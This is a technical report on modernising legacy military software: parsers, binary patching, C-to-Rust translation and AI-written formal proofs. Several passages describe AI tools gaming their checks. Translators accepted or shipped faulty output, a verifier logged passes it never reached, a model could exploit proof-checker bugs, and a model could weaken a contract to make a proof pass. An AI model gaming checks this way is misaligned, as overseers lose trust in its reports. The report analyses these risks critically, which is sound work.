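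### How hand-written parsers fail

An attacker's data reaches the parser before most other parts of the program. JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, shows how easily programmers get parsing wrong. Its grammar fits on a page, yet Wallach lists 21 flaws in libraries that handle it, nearly all of them in C or C++. (He had Google's Gemini compile the list, and warns that it may contain mistakes.)

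One flaw in the cJSON library appeared when text ended with a backslash. In JSON, a backslash changes the meaning of the next character, so a parser may skip both characters. If the backslash is the last character, the parser skips past the end of the text and reads whatever is stored there. In another library, RapidJSON, a number in the input could make the parser's arithmetic overflow. In a third, Jansson, an attacker could slow the program down by choosing field names that collided in a lookup table.

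These mistakes share a cause: a hand-written parser usually checks the input in many scattered places while using it, and a single missing check is enough to cause one.

Parsers can also fail without any memory error. Suppose a command to a drone contains the field "speed" twice, first as 10 and then as 90. A security filter that keeps the first value approves the command, but a motor controller that keeps the last one sets the speed to 90. Wallach warns that a buggy parser is dangerous even in a memory-safe language, because programs base security decisions on its output.

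### Generating a parser from a description

Fisher advises engineers never to write a parser by hand. DARPA's Safe Documents (SafeDocs) programme developed tools that make this advice practical. One of them is DaeDaLus, a data description language in which an engineer describes a format. The tool then generates a memory-safe parser for that format in any of several programming languages.

Here is a small command message, in a simplified notation and not in DaeDaLus's own:

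```
Command =
    kind      one byte, either 1 or 2
    length    one byte, at most 64
    body      exactly `length` bytes
    end of input
```

For each field, the generated code checks that enough bytes remain, reads them and tests the condition. If any check fails, the parser rejects the whole message and the program receives nothing. Otherwise the program receives a structure with three fields and never touches the raw bytes. Four inputs show the effect:

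| Bytes received | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 10, 20, 30 | Accepted | The body has the three bytes that the message declares |
| 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 | Rejected | The message declares five bytes but only three remain |
| 1, 2, 10, 20, 30 | Rejected | One byte is left over |
| 7, 3, 10, 20, 30 | Rejected | There is no command of kind 7 |

The message that declares five bytes gives a false length, as a Heartbleed attack does. The generator adds a check wherever a description contains a length, so the engineer can't forget it. But the engineer can still get the description wrong. Without the line "end of input", the parser would accept the message with a byte left over, and an attacker could hide data there.

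The generator becomes part of the trusted base. A bug in it could affect every parser it produces, although one repair would also fix them all. The system still needs authentication because a parser cannot determine whether the sender has the right to give a command.

Teams that have to stay with C can use Hammer, a parsing library from the same DARPA collection. The programmer combines small parsers into larger ones. For example, a JSON array is a left bracket, then values separated by commas, then a right bracket, and the code to parse it looks much like that description. Hammer handles the errors internally.

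If the old program exists only as a binary, engineers can run the generated parser in front of it, on a separate partition or a small computer. This filter should build a new message from the fields it parsed rather than pass on the original bytes. The old program then receives every command in one standard form, which prevents the trick with the two speeds. The filter can't inspect encrypted messages, so it has to run after the system decrypts them.

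### What SafeDocs did with PDF

PDF is much harder to describe than a command message. The format allows many ways to write the same document, and real files often break the official standard but open anyway. The number of catalogued flaws related to PDF rose from single digits to 181 a year, according to a chart Wallach shows.

Researchers in DARPA's SafeDocs programme studied the files people actually use. Their tools ran many existing parsers on the same file and compared the results. DARPA also lists a collection of 8 million real PDFs among the programme's products. The researchers then wrote a machine-readable description of the format as people use it. One result was the Arlington PDF Model, which describes the objects in a PDF. They also removed ambiguities and simplified the syntax until automated verification tools could handle it. According to DARPA, this produced verified, memory-safe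 parsers for common document formats, as well as scanners that only check whether a file is well formed.

DARPA calls the prototypes successful but doesn't say how many malicious files they stopped or how many legitimate ones they refused. A buyer needs both numbers, because a scanner could stop every malicious file by refusing all files. If a scanner wrongly refused one file in a thousand, it would refuse 8,000 of those 8 million. Military message formats should be easier to handle than PDF, because they have fewer senders and one organisation can usually change the standard.

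### Does parsing account for 80% of vulnerabilities?

DARPA claims that roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue, are related to parsing. It gives no source or method, and its staff describe the figure differently. Wallach writes that hand-written parsers in C and C++ are "(arguably)" the source of 80% of the list. Fisher writes that a verified parser eliminates 80% of "data ingest vulnerabilities", which is a much smaller claim. For example, if 30% of all flaws arose when programs took in data, removing 80% of those would eliminate 24% of the total.

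The share of flaws attributed to parsing depends heavily on how parsing is defined. Wallach's list of 21 flaws allows a rough check of a narrow definition, in which parsing means only reading the input. At least six of the flaws are in functions that edit, search or write out data after the parser has finished. Parsing therefore accounts for at most 15 of the 21, or 71%, in libraries whose main purpose is parsing. The share should be lower in a catalogue that also covers operating systems, websites and routers. The list is too small to settle the matter, but it makes 80% look unlikely under the narrow definition.

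A broader definition that counts code injection as an attack on parsers, as Wallach suggests, could reach 80%. In SQL injection, for instance, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database query, and the database executes part of the text as a command. But the database parses that query correctly. The fault is in how the website built the query, so a verified parser in the database would not prevent the attack.

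Two people could test the claim in a week or so by writing down a definition, drawing 200 random entries from the catalogue and classifying them independently. If the true share were 80%, about 19 out of 20 such samples would show between 74% and 86%. Until someone does this, a programme manager would learn more from classifying the past flaws of the system in question than from the claim. Generated parsers are worth having even if the true share is 30%, because they protect the code that strangers can reach.

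### Splitting a program into compartments

A partition on seL4 isolates one program from another, but an old program is often a single large block. Its image-decoding code, for example, can write to the memory that holds its encryption keys. DARPA's Compartmentalization and Privilege Management (CPM) programme aims to split such programs automatically into compartments and give each one only the access it needs.

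In the design Fisher shows, the computer has a second unit that labels data with its type, bounds in memory and compartment. For each instruction, the unit checks the labels against a set of access rules. No rule permits the image decoder to write to a key, so if it tries, the unit raises an alarm that interrupts the program.

The difficult part is working out how much access each compartment needs, because rules that are too generous protect very little and rules that are too strict interrupt equipment that works. A tool that learned the rules by watching test runs might block an emergency procedure that nobody ran during the tests. Fisher's slides contain no results for CPM, and the design in them needs hardware that old vehicles don't have.

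### Patching a program without its source code

Suppose someone finds a flaw in a vehicle's brake controller and the manufacturer no longer has the source code. DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme, AMP, developed tools for this case. Fisher outlines the process:

1. A tool turns the binary back into something like source code, concentrating on the part that the patch affects.
2. An engineer makes the change there.
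3. Another tool compiles the change and inserts it into the binary, with evidence for whoever has to certify the result.

An ordinary decompiler isn't enough because it can produce source code equivalent to the program without showing where the patch belongs. Keeping the patch small also matters because it leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so engineers have less to retest.

Mills and colleagues report that in 2024 the Army used AMP on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. They say a red team that had hacked the system still could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved. They don't say which flaws the engineers patched, what access the red team had or how long it tried.

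Their claim is also stronger than one would expect from a patch, which closes only one way in. To stop intruders who are already inside, the engineers would have had to change code that every command passes through, for example by making the steering controller check that each command came from the operator. Perhaps they did, but the public account has too little detail for others to copy or judge the work, so a manager who wants the same protection should ask for the red team's report.

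AMP only helps with known flaws. Compilers discard most of the names and types that make source code readable, so the tool has to reconstruct them, and an error could put the patch in the wrong place. Some devices also run only software with the manufacturer's digital signature, so even a correct patch may be unusable if the manufacturer has gone out of business.

### Replacing old code piece by piece

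V-SPELLS (Verified Security and Performance Enhancement of Large Legacy Software) is DARPA's programme for replacing parts of an old system with verified code. Fisher lists five steps: untangle, separate, recover abstractions, re-implement, and flatten and verify.

In an old radio's software, for example, the same routines might decode messages, choose a route for them and write to a log. Engineers first identify the lines that decode messages and separate them from the rest behind a defined interface. Then they recover an abstraction, a model of what the decoder does but not how it does it, and write a new decoder from the model. Finally, they merge the new layers into efficient code and verify the result. The radio keeps working throughout, and the team can start with the most exposed part and stop when the money runs out.

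The model is the weak point because it comes from the old code. If the old decoder accepts messages with a wrong length, that may be a programmer's mistake, or another radio in the fleet may send such messages and need them accepted. Someone who knows the equipment has to decide whether each oddity is a requirement or a bug, because the code alone doesn't show which it is. Otherwise, the new decoder may inherit a vulnerability.

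Neither Fisher nor Mills and colleagues report a result from V-SPELLS on a system in service. Amazon replaced its access-control software with a verified version, which suggests that replacing one component at a time can work, but Amazon had its own source code and specialists.

### What Rust guarantees

In Rust, every piece of data has one owner. When the owner is finished with it, the program frees the memory, and the compiler rejects any code that would use the data afterwards. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but either many may read it or one may change it, never both at once. Arrays carry their length, and the program checks any position that the compiler can't prove valid. According to Wallach, rewriting all C and C++ in safe Rust would eliminate buffer overflows, the use of freed memory, and errors in which a program treats one type of data as another.

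As with the CrowdStrike update, memory safety alone doesn't keep a program running. Wallach traces an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 to Rust code that stopped when an expected value was missing. For a website, stopping is usually better than corrupting memory, but for a flight controller it may be just as bad. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) also points out that Rust by default leaves some arithmetic checks out of the version of a program that a company ships.

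These guarantees don't extend to unsafe blocks, where programmers can use raw memory addresses and the compiler doesn't check that they do so correctly. A bad write in an unsafe block can corrupt data anywhere in the program, even if only 1% of the code is unsafe.

A drop-in replacement for a C library can't avoid unsafe code altogether, because the C programs that call it pass it raw addresses. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a sensible arrangement in which the compiler rejects unsafe code in the translated core and only thin wrappers around the core may use it. An auditor has to read those wrappers. Okhravi and colleagues saw one team produce a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that duplicated all of the function's work instead of calling it.

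### TRACTOR's results

TRACTOR's six teams started in June 2025. Some rely mostly on machine learning and others mostly on program analysis. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool that combines the two, rewriting C in small steps and using program analysis to check the AI's work. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, the translated code should match what a skilled Rust developer would write. MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs the tests.

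The first set of tests, Battery 01, contains 150 small programs that don't allocate memory while they run. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) quotes the first evaluation report, in which the teams translated 82.2% of the programs correctly on average. The weakest team translated 48.0% (72 programs) and the strongest 98.7% (148 programs). *ORBIT* dates the report to 2024, but the teams hadn't started by then, so the evaluation must be later. In his 2026 talk, Wallach said it was too early to call any team a winner or a loser.

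These programs are tiny, with a median of 26 lines for the artificial ones and 38 for those taken from real projects. Battery 02 is harder and includes programs that allocate memory and share data, but it still leaves out concurrent programs, which are common in vehicles. The latest large test is a modified version of libgit2, a library of roughly 100,000 lines, about the size of a real mission computer's software.

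Researchers outside the programme have used the same tests. Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, built ACTOR, in which an AI agent translates a whole project and then compares the result with the original. They ran it and several other translators on 338 test cases. But 128 of those cases are configurations of a single program, the SPHINCS+ digital signature software, so the table also gives the results without it:

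| Translator | Passed, of 338 | Passed without SPHINCS+, of 210 | Unsafe share of all its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR, best version | 325 | 197 | 50% |
| C2Rust, fixed rules without AI | 204 | 204 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, a single request | 154 | 154 | 10% |
| SmartC2Rust, rules and AI | 40 | 40 | 2% |

ACTOR's large lead comes entirely from SPHINCS+. On everything else, C2Rust passed slightly more tests, although much of its output is essentially C written in Rust syntax and adds little safety. The translators that produced the least unsafe code failed most often. SmartC2Rust was at a particular disadvantage because it needs someone to write a test driver for every library function. AI models have improved since these runs, so pass rates have probably risen, but a buyer should always ask for both the pass rate and the share of unsafe code.

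Farrukh and colleagues tried their own translator on 13 of the hardest programs in Battery 01, and it translated nine completely correctly. In one of the other four, the AI introduced a subtle error by replacing C's function for raising a number to a power with a less precise Rust function. The results differed only slightly, but a navigation program might accumulate such differences for hours.

*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that none of the automated techniques it examined consistently matched human translations on every measure of quality. Human translations can also contain errors, as did 13 of the 100 hand-translated test suites in a different benchmark that Schesch and Ernst used.

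### Checking a translation against the original

A code translator's pass rate depends on the tests used to check its translations. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) ran published translations from 11 AI-based translators and the original C on the same newly generated inputs and compared every output. All 11 translators had released faulty translations. Hassnain counted 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, and in 81 of those cases the checks had never compared the two programs on an input that revealed the fault.

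ACTOR was among them. Of the 149 translations that Hassnain could test, 36 had defects, and ACTOR had counted 26 of those as correct. About half of ACTOR's defects involved reading numbers. For example, C's standard functions accept " 12" with a leading space, but the Rust function rejects it. Nine of the accepted translations crashed on missing input or on bytes that weren't valid text. Translation had therefore introduced new faults into input handling, the part of a program that an attacker can reach most easily.

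His results suggest five precautions for anyone who commissions a translation:

- Compare everything the two programs produce, including error codes and files. One test suite reported success even when its tests failed, and the translator looked only at that report.
- Use inputs that the translator never saw while it was repairing its work.
- Plant bugs in the translation on purpose and count how many the tests catch. Hassnain's own tests caught between 20% and 91%, depending on the translator, so he probably missed some defects.
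- If a verification tool reports success, make sure that it reached the comparison. One translator, VERT, recorded 90 passes from a model checker that had never got that far. VERT had accepted a function that returned 9 where the original returned 15.
- Ship the exact version that passed. Another translator, FLOURINE, released 20 files that its own check had rejected.

Undefined behaviour makes the comparison harder. The C standard uses this term for operations, such as writing outside a block of memory, after which the program may do anything. Hassnain ignores inputs that trigger it, and TRACTOR's automatic scoring skips those its testers know about. This is reasonable, since the Rust version shouldn't reproduce a buffer overflow, but it can hide important cases.

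Wallach gives the example of a C program that copies a password into an eight-byte block and compares it with the correct one. A long input overwrites the neighbouring variable, which records whether the login succeeded, and lets an attacker in. Gemini translated the program into safe Rust without the flaw. But the correct password has eight characters, and C adds a zero byte to the end of text, so even the correct password overflows the block by one byte. A tester who discards every input that causes undefined behaviour would never test a successful login. Someone has to review the discarded inputs by hand and decide what the new program should do with them.

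For a small critical routine, an SMT solver may be able to prove that the C code and its Rust translation behave the same way on every valid input. The translation would then also reproduce any logic errors in the C code, such as a flaw that lets a maintenance account skip the login.

### Choosing a route

Every system should have the interface list, the generated parsers or filters, and as much isolation as its hardware allows. What to do next depends on the source code, the money and the damage that a failure could cause:

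| Situation | What to do after filtering and isolating |
|---|---|
| No source code, no known flaw | Leave the program alone, and plan to replace it if a failure could kill someone |
| No source code, a known flaw | Patch the binary with tools like AMP's |
| Source code, small budget | Rewrite only the parts that handle outside data |
| Source code, larger budget, failures are costly but recoverable | Translate into Rust, outermost parts first, and test against the original |
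| Source code, a failure could cost lives or an aircraft | Replace the critical part with a small verified program, as V-SPELLS intends |

At $1,000 a line, rewriting only the 5,000 lines of message handling in an 87,000-line program would cost $5 million, compared with $87 million for the whole program. If those lines contain most of the flaws that an outsider could reach, few other ways of spending the money would improve security as much.

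Of DARPA's three approaches to old code, only translation has public results for comparing tools. A manager who prefers AMP or V-SPELLS should first pay for a trial on one component and have a red team attack it before and after. Translation should wait if the old program lacks good tests and nobody can explain its odd behaviour, because nobody could then tell a faulty translation from a correct one.

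## Use AI to write the proofs

Replacing the critical part of an old program with a verified one makes sense only if the proof takes a reasonable amount of work to write. The seL4 team needed 20 person-years for one small kernel. In December 2025, Kleppmann (2025) guessed in *Prediction* that perhaps a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, and he expected language models to take over the work within a few years. By November 2026, AI had written proofs hundreds of times longer than seL4's, for programs that nobody had designed to be verified.

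### Why proofs suit language models

Language models make mistakes, and in ordinary programming many mistakes get past the tests. Suppose a model gets a hard task right in 10% of attempts and keeps trying until something passes. If the task is to write code, and the tests accept 5% of wrong answers, then 1,000 attempts produce 100 right answers that pass and 45 wrong ones. Nearly a third of the accepted answers are wrong, and more attempts don't improve that share. Hassnain found this problem in the C-to-Rust translators, whose own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations.

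A sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so the model can fail many times without anyone having to read the failures. With the same 10% success rate, the chance of at least one valid proof in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Kleppmann calls proof-writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any nonsense the model invents, and the model has to try again.

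Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it the same way each time. The checker also has to be sound. Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a checker, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that people discussing a new Lean proof now consider whether a model could have exploited a bug in Lean's core. It adds that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs. The concern is reasonable, since a model that makes millions of attempts is also testing the checker for bugs, even if nobody intended it to.

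### The loop

An engineer can set up the work like this:

1. State the theorem.
2. Have the model attempt a proof.
3. Run the proof checker, which accepts the proof or returns an error.
4. Have the model read the error and repair the proof, or the program if the program is at fault.
5. Check again, and repeat until the proof passes or the budget runs out.

The message-copy routine shows what happens inside the loop. In its original form, the routine never compared L, the length the sender declared, with R, the number of bytes that had arrived. Here is a first attempt, in Lean, to prove that it reads only bytes that have arrived:

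```
theorem read_ok (i L R : Nat) (h1 : i < L) : i < R := by
  exact h1
```

The first line introduces three whole numbers, an assumption named `h1` that *i* < L, and the conclusion that *i* < R. The second line offers the assumption as the proof. Lean rejects it and reports that it received a proof of *i* < L where it needed one of *i* < R. The model can try other steps, but none will work, because the statement is false when R = 19, L = 20 and *i* = 19. After a few failures, a well-designed agent should stop trying to prove the statement and look for a counterexample.

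The counterexample shows that the program is wrong, so the model adds the missing check. Inside the loop the proof can now use the fact that L ≤ R:

```
theorem read_ok (i L R : Nat) (h1 : i < L) (h2 : L ≤ R) : i < R := by
  exact Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le h1 h2
```

The long name refers to a fact in Lean's library that, for numbers a, b and c, if a < b and b ≤ c, then a < c. Lean accepts this proof.

The model could also get `h2` without changing the program, by adding L ≤ R to the routine's precondition. The checker would accept this too, but the routine would still be open to attack. An engineer should therefore let the model change the program and the proof, but never the top-level theorem or its assumptions.

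When a proof attempt fails, an interactive prover helps the model more than a solver does. A solver may report only that it ran out of time, whereas Lean and Rocq show which statement remains unproved and which assumptions are available at that point.

People's work has shifted towards guiding the AI and reviewing the statements and definitions it uses. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account of the method, a formal methods expert was surprised that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone, though it still needed him as a "project manager" to guide the whole job. Succinct, a cryptography company, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations. For a full cryptographic protocol, that can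 mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean. The team had Claude set the Lean text beside theorem statements in English, which made the review much easier, and found the whole exercise less work than checking the original paper's arguments by hand.

### Anthropic and Theorem's 123 libraries

Someone still has to write the theorem, and for most software nobody has. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, found a source of ready-made theorems. Their study, which Anthropic published on 22 October 2026, used libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each library comes with entry points, small programs that pass the fuzzer's bytes to a function in the library. A theorem can cover every possible input, including those the fuzzer never tries.

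OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the researchers converted these tests automatically into formal specifications, which Claude then proved in Rocq. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what the theorems cover. For each of the 239 entry points in 123 libraries, the theorem has roughly this form:

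for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program, run in the modelled environment, exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could test a noticeable fraction of them.

OpenNET and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) both put the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, an average of some 750,000 per entry point. Keles writes of a billion lines. For one compiled program, OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. By Kleppmann's count, seL4 needed 23 lines of proof for each line of C. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer for the same amount of code. This would be a serious fault if people had to write or read the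 proofs, but here the length mostly affects how much computing it takes to produce and check them.

The researchers worked on compiled programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, rather than on source code. This way, the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, and one model of the processor works for programs written in any language. Nobody has to rewrite the library in a language built for verification either, which matters to the Defense Department because it has so much old C code.

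### What a no-crash theorem leaves out

The theorems are much weaker than functional correctness. An XML library that returned an empty document for every file would satisfy them, just as the version of the copy routine that did nothing was memory-safe. The theorems cover more when an entry point includes an assertion. If the test compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, a proof that the assertion never fails covers that requirement too.

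A program can also leak secrets without crashing. A small Heartbleed request could return old data without reading outside a block of memory, so proving only that the program never crashes or reads out of bounds would not rule out this leak.

The limit on input size excludes some known bugs. The flaw in libxml2 that survived years of fuzzing needed an input of more than two gigabytes, over 30 times the limit. The theorems also don't cover functions that no entry point calls, so it would be misleading to call any of the 123 "a verified library".

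The proofs also apply only to a model of a single-threaded Linux process on RISC-V, with all the code in one file. OpenNET notes that they don't cover problems with threads, libraries loaded at run time, or hardware that malfunctions. Compiling the same library for an Arm or x86 processor produces different instructions, which the theorem doesn't cover. Much of the benefit still carries over, because a bug fixed in the source code is fixed for every processor. But a contractor whose vehicle runs on Arm could not put the RISC-V theorem in a safety file.

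x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, but Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows that it is feasible. A week after Anthropic's study, his team announced what it believes is the first published machine-checked proof covering a Linux process that runs a 64-bit x86 program from start to finish. The program includes glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Leip's colleagues combined leading AI models with guidance from human experts, and they intend the result as a framework that others can reuse. If it works as they hope, the choice of processor will soon be a small obstacle.

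### The bugs the proofs exposed

While trying to prove the theorems, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. The bugs included both logic errors and memory errors, and Anthropic says some had gone undetected for years. One of them, in the XML library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer and is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

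These bugs are stronger evidence for DARPA's case than the line count. Projects in OSS-Fuzz are among the most heavily tested open-source software, so easy bugs would probably have been found earlier. When a proof fails because the program is wrong, the failure shows the exact step that can go wrong, even if only a rare input triggers it.

The bugs also limit who benefits. A program that crashes can't be proved crash-free, so each proof must apply to a version without the bug. Like a patch, a proof of existing software doesn't help a ship that still runs last year's libexpat until somebody installs the new version.

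The team also tried for stronger results on a few programs. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression format, meets the format's published standard. It also generated an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, with a Verus proof that it follows Python's rules. But someone first had to turn those rules into a formal specification, and no proof can show that the specification matches the Python people use. To check this, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and the existing Python one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving up to about 850 differences, all known edge cases.

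### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind set out to prove a harder property of a single program. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 10 November 2026) presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that write proofs in Lean. The agents verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, down to the machine instructions. Cryptographers had studied the design of Signal's protocol for years, but a coding error can make even a sound design insecure.

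*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the agents ran on a version of Google's Gemini called Carbon and took four weeks. DeepMind says this kind of task used to take expert teams years. Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents wrote the proofs.

The program they verified was much smaller than the Signal app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes a test program that uses part of libsignal, Signal's own library, for one-to-one sessions and messages. The result doesn't extend to group chats or to the app on a user's phone. Headlines like Ferreira's (2026) *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* can make this easy to miss. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, rightly warns that nobody has proved Signal free of bugs.

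According to Schock, only about 1% of the codebase needed human review. How much work that is depends on what the codebase includes. Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proofs at over three million lines and EconoTimes puts them at about 6.5 million, perhaps because they counted different things. If the 1% refers to all those lines, people had to review between 30,000 and 65,000 lines. At 1,000 lines a day, which is fast for this kind of reading, one reviewer would need between six weeks and three months.

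DeepMind also tested its theorem by putting two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove it secure, since a prover can fail on correct code too. It also shows that the security property isn't so weak that any program would satisfy it. But two bugs are very few, and the team knew about both beforehand. A buyer could repeat the test with 20 or 30 bugs chosen by people outside the project.

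Signal's staff gave feedback on the method, and Ehren Kret, Signal's technology chief, praised it. The staff know better than anyone what the protocol should guarantee, but they can't audit the work independently because they advised on it.

Keles, a software researcher who writes about testing and verification, has assessed both projects as an outsider. He credits Anthropic and DeepMind for stating their limitations and what their proofs assume. He also approves of working on compiled programs, but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and a Linux process are large and also need checking. He thinks people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and name the properties they have verified instead.

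### Keeping a proof valid when the code changes

A weapon system may be in service for 30 years, and its software will change many times. Each change can break a proof that used to work, even if the new code is correct. Engineers call the work of mending it proof repair. How much repair is needed depends on the change, as the copy routine shows:

| Change to the routine | What breaks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
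| Enlarge the output block and its check from 256 to 512 bytes | Any step that mentions 256 | Change the number and rerun the proof |
| Return the number of bytes copied instead of OK | The contract, and the proof of every routine that calls this one | Rewrite the contract and the callers |
| Copy from the last byte to the first | The loop invariant, since the routine no longer copies the first *i* bytes first | Find a new invariant |

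A solver can often handle the first change on its own. The third is a trivial edit for a programmer, but repairing the proof takes someone who understands it. If only a specialist can do that, every small improvement has to wait for one, and managers will be tempted to stop maintaining the proof.

DARPA's PROVERS programme (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) is meant to remove this dependence by giving ordinary software engineers tools to maintain proofs themselves as the code changes. The "pipeline" is the series of automatic builds and tests that most software teams already run after each change. With proof tools in the pipeline, an engineer would learn about a broken proof the same way they learn about a failed test.

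Proof repair suits language models because the new proof can usually reuse most of the old one. The model can run the same loop, starting from the old proof. The risks are also the same. A model that can't repair the proof may weaken the contract instead, and sometimes the proof fails because the programmer has just introduced a bug. The pipeline should therefore stop and ask a person whenever the repair changes a contract or the program.

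Proofs about compiled programs need repair more often than proofs about source code, because a new compiler version can produce different instructions from unchanged source. A 600,000-line proof about the old instructions may then fail in many places. Nobody will repair that by hand, so anyone who adopts this approach is committing to rerun the AI for every release.

A programme manager can test any proof repair tool, from PROVERS or elsewhere, on the project's own history. The manager can apply the last hundred changes to a verified component one at a time, counting how many proofs the tool repairs alone and recording how long engineers with no training in logic take to repair the rest. The engineers' repair time matters more, since training ordinary engineers was one of the drawbacks DARPA listed.

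### What AI does to the price

Kleppmann says formal verification is rare because, for most systems, the bugs cost less than the proof that would prevent them. He adds that the users often pay for the bugs instead of the developer.

At seL4's rate of about half a person-day per line, proving a 5,000-line message handler by hand would take 2,500 person-days, or a little over 11 person-years. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, that is about $2.8 million. If a break-in through this code would cost $20 million and has a 5% chance of happening over the system's life, the expected loss is $1 million, so the proof isn't worth buying even if it would remove the whole risk.

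Now suppose AI writes the proof and specialists spend 100 days on the specification and the review, at a cost of about $114,000. The proof is worth buying if the computing costs less than roughly $890,000. If the software has 20 releases and the AI has to redo the proof for each, the limit is about $44,000 a release. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows that a buyer needs to ask the supplier for the computing cost per release and the hours of human review, not the length of the proof.

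It also shows that the cost won't fall to nothing, because cheaper computing reduces only the cost of the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. That agrees with Succinct's experience. AI can also make mistakes in a specification that no proof checker will catch.

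Some of the benefit comes before anyone has finished a proof. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a Claude model to formalise the code of one of the company's developer tools. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which parts of a program run. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this but point out that it doesn't show whether the code is correct. A formal model is also useful afterwards as a reference for fuzzing and for testing later versions.

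A buyer should compare an AI-written proof with an AI search for bugs, since searching has become cheap as well. The category.xyz article *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers verified critical parts of Monad, a blockchain, and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed on a high-effort setting. This suggests that proof finds bugs a search doesn't, but the engineers chose which bugs to write about, and newer models search better than Opus 4.8. A fair trial would give both methods the same code and the same budget, then count the serious flaws each one missed. The article also reports that verification often makes software simpler and sometimes faster.

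For now, the best candidates are smaller programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk but still expensive option, and insists on a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. By that measure, the Little Bird's mission computer, with 87,000 lines of its own code, would no longer be too large to verify, although the Linux it ran still would be.

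### Kleppmann's prediction a year later

On 8 December 2025, Kleppmann argued that verification would probably go mainstream "in the foreseeable future" because it was about to become vastly cheaper, AI-generated code would need it, and its precision would make up for the unreliability of language models.

The first claim has held up very well. A year earlier, nobody would have proposed proving anything about the compiled code of 123 libraries. The third claim has held up just as well, since every large result of 2026 depends on a checker that rejects a model's bad steps.

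The second claim is harder to judge, because most of the best-known proofs are about code that people wrote. But Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, sees AI coding as the main reason for the new interest in formal verification. Engineers understand less of the code that AI agents write, so they want another assurance that it works. And once writing code takes almost no time, a company's remaining gains come from checking it.

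Whether verification has gone mainstream depends on whether the measure is interest or use. Keles thinks it is now hard to deny, and points to the growing number of start-ups and to the leaders of well-known software companies who talk about verification. Gavran cites a large spike in Google searches over two years, new specification languages, and projects to verify whole applications. All of this is evidence of interest. Kleppmann's starting point was that few industrial engineers use formal methods, even those who write software for aircraft and medical devices. Showing that this has changed would require a survey of those engineers, and neither Keles nor Gavran offers such a figure. The largest results so far come from two AI companies with specialist teams.

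Kleppmann also suspected that culture would soon be the limiting factor, because people would be slow to realise the methods had become practical. Fisher had made the same complaint about the Defense Department ten months earlier. Searches and start-ups are multiplying, so ignorance now looks like less of an obstacle. Kleppmann also foresaw the difficulty of knowing whether the proved properties are the ones that matter, which has turned out to be the larger problem.

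AI has made that difficulty worse in one way. Keles guesses that the amount of software described as formally verified has grown perhaps a thousandfold. When a proof took years, he argues, people could assume it proved something worthwhile, because its authors' reputations depended on it and other experts reviewed the work. Now a contractor can produce a million lines of proof of a trivial property in a few weeks, and the proof checker will accept every line.

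## Check what a finished proof covers

An auditor who receives a million lines of proof can rerun the proof checker, but Tolmach and Klaus point out two things it can't settle: whether the formal model describes the real program, and whether the specification describes what people wanted. For military equipment, a buyer also needs to know whether the proof's assumptions hold in the field and what else has to work correctly. That gives the audit four questions:

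1. Does the model match the running code?
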